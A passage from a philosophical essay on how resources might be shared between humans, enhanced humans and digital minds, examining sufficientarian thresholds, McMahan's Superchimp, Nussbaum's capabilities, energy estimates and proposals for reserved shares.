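Hong's theory also doesn't determine whether anyone should enhance. If enhanced people form a new group, it can't rank an outcome that contains them against one that doesn't. The theory is a reasonable defence of humanity against replacement, but it doesn't settle how humans should share resources among themselves.

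### What experts expected in 2025

Mara would have to compete with super-beneficiaries only if some existed. *Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), the expert survey that estimated when digital minds might arrive, also covered this. Respondents were again told to assume that the first digital mind arrives by 2040. They were asked what proportion of the collective welfare of all digital minds existing ten years later will come from minds that each have a greater capacity for welfare than 1,000 humans.

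*Futures with Digital Minds* reports that the most common answer was 0%. The median was 7.5%, and the mean was higher, at 23.1%, because a minority expected such minds to account for a large share. The 67 participants, surveyed in February and March 2025, included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts on AI research or policy, and 7 professional forecasters. Most of the others were philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important, which makes the participants' doubts about super-beneficiaries more notable.

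Some participants thought that ten years was too short for the technical breakthroughs, or that companies would make more money from many small systems than from a few enormous ones. Others suspected that welfare grows more slowly than computing power, or that it makes no sense to say that one mind has 1,000 times another's capacity for welfare. On the other side, participants saw no clear upper limit to a digital mind's welfare, and some thought that utilitarians might build such minds deliberately. One argument was that super-beneficiaries will account for either almost none of the total or nearly all of it, since even a few could outweigh everyone else, which would make 7.5% a poor guide to what will happen.

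Caviola and Saad asked about capacity, not efficiency. A digital mind with a human's capacity that needed only a 120th of the energy would be a super-beneficiary in Shulman and Bostrom's sense, but it wouldn't count towards the survey's 7.5%. Mara would have to get 120 times as much welfare from each year of life to match that mind's efficiency while using as much energy as a human does now.

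## Enough for humans as they are, or as they could become

Someone could object that the rules for dividing resources between Mara and Tom all ignore what matters, which is whether each of them has enough. Philosophers call this view sufficientarianism, and the level at which a person has enough the sufficiency threshold. Sufficientarianism offers a different defence of policy C. Humans with 0.01% of resources might get far less than 90% of what they could have had with everything, but if they have enough, perhaps they have no complaint.

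### What sufficiency requires

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known statement of the view in 1987. He thought people have enough money when they are content, or could reasonably be content, with no more than they have. If everyone had enough, he wrote, "it would be of no moral consequence whether some had more than others". *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016) points out that the amount that is enough can vary with a person's aims and circumstances.

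In 2007 Paula Casal divided the view into a positive thesis, that it is important for people to live above the threshold, and a negative thesis, that no further principle of distribution, such as equality, applies once they do. Farrelly (2007), in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, reports Casal's conclusion that sufficiency can supplement equality and priority to the worse off but can't replace them.

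The positive thesis alone can't justify policy C. It rules out policy B, which leaves humans with nothing, but it is as compatible with giving humans half of everything as it is with policy C. Suppose an ageless person can expect 1,400 years under policy C and 14,000 under policy A. Both lives are far above any threshold people would set based on today's lifespans. The conclusion that the person has no claim to the other 12,600 years requires the negative thesis or something close to it.

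Liam Shields has proposed a weaker thesis, on which our reasons to benefit people change once they have enough, for example by becoming less strong. The ageless person would then keep some claim to the missing years, and we would have to weigh it against what digital minds could do with the same resources. The human would usually lose out, mostly because digital minds gain so much more from each unit of resources, but the loss would still matter.

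Sufficiency can also threaten policy C from the other side. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, defines sufficientarianism as giving priority, for its own sake, to benefits below some threshold over benefits above it. This priority can be absolute, or benefits below the threshold can simply count for more. *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* (2024) argues that absolute priority would be ruinous even today, because rare diseases and hard-to-prevent accidents would use up all discretionary spending until nobody had anything above the threshold.

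Digital minds would make this much worse. Anyone able to copy a mind cheaply could create a billion new minds that lack enough to live on, and absolute priority would require giving them everything that humans had above the threshold. A defender of policy C who relies on sufficiency therefore needs either to give the priority limited weight or to accept strict limits on creating minds that nobody can support.

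### Enough for what kind of creature

A contented dog probably has less welfare than an ordinary adult human, but nobody calls the dog badly off. McMahan's *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* explains this by distinguishing a being's level of well-being from its "fortune", which is how that level compares with some standard. McMahan is writing about what we owe, as a matter of justice, to people born with severe cognitive disabilities, but anyone setting a sufficiency threshold for enhanced humans has to choose among the same standards.

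The most popular standard is the species norm, which compares an individual's well-being with the level that the mental abilities typical of its species make possible. By this standard, a human with a dog's level of well-being would be very unfortunate, but a dog with the same level would not.

McMahan's main counterexample is the Superchimp, an imaginary chimpanzee that scientists have genetically engineered to think and feel like a ten-year-old child. After some years, brain damage leaves it with the mind of an ordinary chimpanzee, and it lives contentedly among other chimpanzees. It seems to have suffered the same kind of misfortune as a human who loses those abilities, even though it is doing fine by the norm for its species.

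McMahan then supposes that Superchimps breed until they outnumber ordinary chimpanzees. The typical abilities of the species have now changed, so ordinary chimpanzees count as unfortunate even though their own lives have not changed. He finds this absurd. By the same reasoning, unenhanced humans would count as unfortunate if most people took an enhancement.

Another standard compares a being with the best abilities it could have been born with. This fails once genetic enhancement is possible, because every human could then have been born with a much better mind, so we would all count as unfortunate. McMahan also considers comparing a being with the highest abilities it has actually had. That works for the Superchimp, but not for a baby whose brain damage prevents further development, because the baby has never had greater abilities than it has now.

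McMahan therefore prefers a standard that also includes the abilities a being had the native potential to develop, though he thinks losing an ability is worse than losing the potential for it. He admits that he can't say where native potential ends. If eye transplants were routine, we would say that someone born blind because of defective eyes had the potential to see. A drug that supplies a missing brain chemical seems to awaken an existing potential, while grafting in new brain tissue seems to add something new, but it is hard to say what the difference is. Among treatments for ageing, switching on a person's own repair genes looks like awakening a potential, while replacing organs every fifty years looks more like adding something.

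By this standard, someone born with a severe cognitive disability need not be badly off, since they may be doing well for the mind they have always had. Many people will reject that conclusion, which Martha Nussbaum's theory avoids. In *Human Dignity and Political Entitlements*, she holds that a minimally just society gives every citizen a threshold level of ten "capabilities", or opportunities to do and be certain things, because a life worthy of human dignity requires all ten. In her theory, the species norm determines which opportunities a creature should have. *Martha Nussbaum*, an outline of her views, gives the example of language, which is a frill for a chimpanzee but essential for a severely disabled human, even if the two have the same abilities.

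Nussbaum's answer about language is attractive, but her norm is less helpful for people who could change their nature. The first capability on her list is being able to live to the end of a human life of normal length. A person who dies of old age at 85 has had that capability in full, even if a cure for ageing was already on sale.

The philosopher Peter Vallentyne raised a related problem for equality in 2005. If justice required equal well-being and covered mice, an ordinary mouse would have a stronger claim to resources than almost any human, because its well-being is so much lower. One way to avoid this is to compare each being's well-being with its capacity, the most it could have with its present mind. A contented mouse would then have no claim to more. But capacity differs from potential, the most a being could have with a mind it might develop. A baby, for example, has a small capacity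 but a large potential. If scientists could turn mice into the equivalent of Superchimps, mice might also gain a large potential, and they would again have a very strong claim to resources.

### Three thresholds

The threshold at which humans living beside digital minds have enough could depend on human nature as it is now, on each person's nature as it changes, or on the best nature a person could reach. The table uses energy as a rough measure of what "enough" would take in each case. The figures assume that the 2,400 watts the average person uses today is enough for a present human, and that an emulation runs on 2026 chips and needs 10¹⁷ operations a second.

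| Person | Enough by present human nature | Enough by their own nature as it changes | Enough by the best nature they could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets richer, with no other change | 2,400 W for 80 years | 2,400 W for 80 years | At least 4,800 W for 1,430 years |
| Has a higher baseline happiness | 2,400 W for 80 years | 2,400 W for 80 years, plus the treatment | More, if a larger brain can feel more pleasure |
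| Wants a cure for ageing but can't get it | 2,400 W for 80 years | 2,400 W for 80 years | At least 4,800 W for 1,430 years |
| Has stopped ageing | 2,400 W for 80 years | 4,800 W for 1,430 years | More, as long as safety adds years |
| Is far more intelligent, with an attached computer | 2,400 W for 80 years | 27,400 W for 80 years | More, as long as a larger mind adds welfare |
| Runs on a computer | 2,400 W for 80 years | 25,000 W for as long as they run | More, as long as speed or copies add welfare |

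**Present human nature.** By this threshold, a woman who dies of heart failure at 80 had enough, even if everyone she knew had stopped ageing and she couldn't afford to. Frankfurt's test requires that she could reasonably have been content with that, which is hard to believe. The threshold also works badly for people who have already changed. An ageless person who received 80 years' energy at 2,400 watts would use it up in 40 years. An emulated person on 2,400 watts would run at about a tenth of normal speed and experience fewer than eight subjective years in 80 calendar years.

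A defender of a fixed threshold can answer that it is meant to secure a decent life, and that lacking what lies beyond human nature is not a misfortune. McMahan notes that we don't think ourselves unfortunate for not being gods. He would be better off if he could fly, but nobody pities him, because nobody else can either. A fixed threshold also prevents people like Mara from raising their claims by enhancing themselves.

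This is a good answer for abilities that nobody has, but less good for a treatment that already exists and works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, vaccines are a problem for theories that limit medicine to restoring normal function, because they can raise the body's defences above the normal range and almost everyone still accepts them as medicine. Stopping ageing would prevent heart disease, cancer and dementia, so it seems to count as medicine too. Even someone who judges "enough" by present human nature could then count it as part of "enough", although people would live far longer than any human has.

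**Each person's nature as it changes.** Suppose that having enough means reaching 80% of the welfare one's nature allows. A woman has 90 units out of a possible 100. An enhancement raises her maximum to 1,000 and her actual welfare to 400. Her welfare has more than quadrupled, but it has fallen from 90% to 40% of her maximum, so justice now requires giving her another 400 units. McMahan accepts a version of this result, saying that someone whose capacity for well-being rose while their actual state stayed the same would be worse off. But the person who can't get the cure for ageing gains no new claim under this threshold, because her nature hasn't changed.

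The Superchimp shows why someone might accept a rising threshold anyway. Once a person has become ageless or moved onto a computer, taking away what keeps them that way would be a catastrophe for them. An economy that used all of the Sun's output could also easily meet the increase in most of these cases.

The threshold would work better if it covered what a person needs to maintain their changed nature, rather than a percentage of the welfare they could now reach. The woman with 400 units would then have enough as long as she could maintain her new mind and had a reasonable chance to use it. Copying would still be a problem, because each copy is a person who needs as much energy as the original.

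If the threshold for having enough is **the best nature a person could reach**, the woman who dies at 80 has a strong claim to the cure. But if people can always add more years, copies or mental power, no one ever has enough. Giving priority to people below the threshold then makes no difference, because everyone is below it. The only reason left is to keep making lives better without end, which amounts to maximising. Digital minds could also improve, so humans would have no special protection.

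Perhaps there is a limit to the best nature a particular person could reach while remaining that person. In the earlier example of enhanced intelligence, someone gained almost nothing from raising k from 7 to 11, because the extra capacity weakened their connection to their present self. If most enhancements work like this, the threshold could be high but finite. But the argument doesn't cover safer houses and vehicles, which add years without directly changing anyone's character, or copies, which can start out exactly like the original.

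### Enough to be free to choose

A threshold could guarantee the option of enhancement without requiring everybody to reach a given level of welfare. Bostrom and Shulman's first suggested minimum is similar, giving everyone access to "posthuman" paths of development. A person would have enough if they could afford any enhancement with a fixed price or a steady upkeep. This would cover a cure for ageing, but not the extra years people could gain by spending ever more on safety.

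Keeping an ageless body alive and running a computer with a brain's processing power would take about 30,000 watts per person, if the brain needs 10¹⁷ operations a second. For eight billion people, that is about 12 times as much energy as humanity uses now. It is still less than a trillionth of the Sun's output, so in an economy that used all the Sun's energy, policy C would provide enough many times over.

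In a smaller economy, the same 0.01% might not be enough. If the economy used only 10,000 times as much energy as today's, each person would get 2,400 watts under policy C. This would support an ordinary modern life but not the option of a different kind of life, which would take 0.125% of the total. A policy meant to ensure sufficiency should therefore set an amount per person first, then calculate the percentage from it.

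Timmer argues that a threshold can belong to the most plausible theory of justice even if no fact about the world or human nature fixes where it lies. Societies already accept such thresholds, like the voting age. Timmer's argument could support guaranteeing a computer with a brain's processing power, even if it seems arbitrary not to guarantee one twice as powerful. He also notes that some sufficientarians use several thresholds on one scale. For humans and digital minds, the strongest priority could go to keeping people alive, a weaker one to keeping enhancement available, and little or none to anything above that.

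### People who refuse

Under the best-nature threshold, someone who declines every enhancement is badly off, even if she wants nothing else. A threshold based on options avoids this, because she had the option and turned it down. Nussbaum's capabilities work the same way, since someone who fasts with a full larder still has the opportunity to eat.

Refusing enhancement could still make life harder. McMahan imagines waking up to find that everyone else's mental powers have increased overnight. You would be at a disadvantage in any competition, would probably be lonely, and would feel that you had missed a great benefit. He also imagines that you live in a small colony on a distant planet and hear that everyone on Earth has been enhanced. You probably wouldn't feel unfortunate, as long as the other colonists were still like you.

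McMahan concludes that the feeling of missing out depends on whom a person identifies with, and that this is too arbitrary to support a claim of justice. He may be right about the feeling, but having no friends and being unable to understand the laws do not depend on whom a person identifies with. People who refuse enhancement might need very little extra energy, but they would need communities of their own and institutions they can understand.

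People who refuse an enhancement should also be able to change their minds. A man who turns down a cure for ageing at 30 may feel differently at 70, so his entitlement to it shouldn't lapse. Children are a harder case, because their parents may refuse for them. Some enhancements may work only on embryos, as the Far Out Initiative suspects is true of Jo Cameron's condition. If so, money set aside for the child couldn't restore the option later.

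### Fixing shares too early

Estimates of the power an emulated person would need differ by a factor of ten billion. Nobody knows what it would take to maintain an ageless body, so anyone who fixed the human share of resources now would be guessing. A government that fixed its medical budget forever in 1950 would have made no allowance for long-term dialysis, which became practical only around 1960. In 1972 the US Congress agreed to fund dialysis for nearly everyone with kidney failure.

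Bostrom and Shulman warn against making many permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the will to reverse them. This warning applies to sufficiency. If having enough means being content, and doctors can edit brains, a government could ensure everyone has enough by making them content with very little. Frankfurt's word "reasonably" is supposed to exclude this, but people might sincerely say after the edit that their contentment was reasonable.

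Waiting is also risky, because new digital minds will have claims as soon as they exist, and it is hard to take back resources that are keeping somebody alive. One compromise is to settle a minimum for humans early and hold some of the rest in reserve. Humans might get 0.01% and digital minds 98.99%, while the remaining 1% could stay unallocated for a thousand years in case either group turns out to need more than expected.

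If nobody used that 1%, a thousand years of waiting would waste about two billionths of the energy the Sun will give off in the next five billion years. Total utilitarians could easily accept this, because on their view it makes no difference when welfare occurs. Since it also makes no difference where, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that total utilitarians' influence might mostly go towards resources in distant galaxies, which would make it easier to keep the reserve close to home. The digital minds alive during those thousand years would lose more, since they could have used the energy themselves.

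Lending digital minds the reserve would avoid the waste. Existing minds could use it to run faster and then slow down again when somebody made a claim, but any new minds created with it would have nothing to run on when the loan ended.

Regular reviews of everyone's share could replace the reserve or follow it, but the side with 99.99% of resources would probably control the reviews. Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to describe a future in which both sides do well than to find an arrangement that reliably stops one from trampling the other later. Timing would also be awkward, because digital minds running a thousand times as fast as humans would experience ten thousand years between reviews held every ten years.

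Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AI systems they call "treaty bots" could enforce permanent agreements. A treaty could set a minimum that nobody may lower and a procedure for raising it as people learn what enhancements require. To avoid rewarding people who enhance just to claim more, the procedure would have to base increases on what it takes to keep an option open to everyone, rather than on what particular people have made themselves need.

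### Which minority humans would resemble

Shulman and Bostrom compare humans with minorities that are expensive to support, including white rhinos, the British royal family, and elderly and disabled people. The comparison makes a protected share look ordinary, but how large the share should be depends a lot on which of these minorities humans resemble.

If humans were like rhinos under conservation, a small fixed reserve would be enough, because present human nature would set the threshold. Conservationists try to meet the needs rhinos already have, not to give them new abilities such as reading. Support for disabled people, by contrast, can grow as technology improves and need not stop at what is normal for the species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether powered wheelchairs should slow down and stop at the distance where a walking person would get tired, so as not to enhance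 their users, but hardly anyone would design them that way. If humans were more like disabled people, their share should increase when new treatments for ageing or new ways of thinking become available.

The comparison with the elderly overlooks that people support them partly because most people expect to grow old themselves. Few digital minds will expect to become biological humans. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a protected human share would be easier to justify if digital minds endorsed it, and that engineers might be able to design them to do so. The engineers would then have to decide whether digital minds should endorse a fixed 0.01% or whatever humans turn out to need, possibly before anyone knew how much the two differ.
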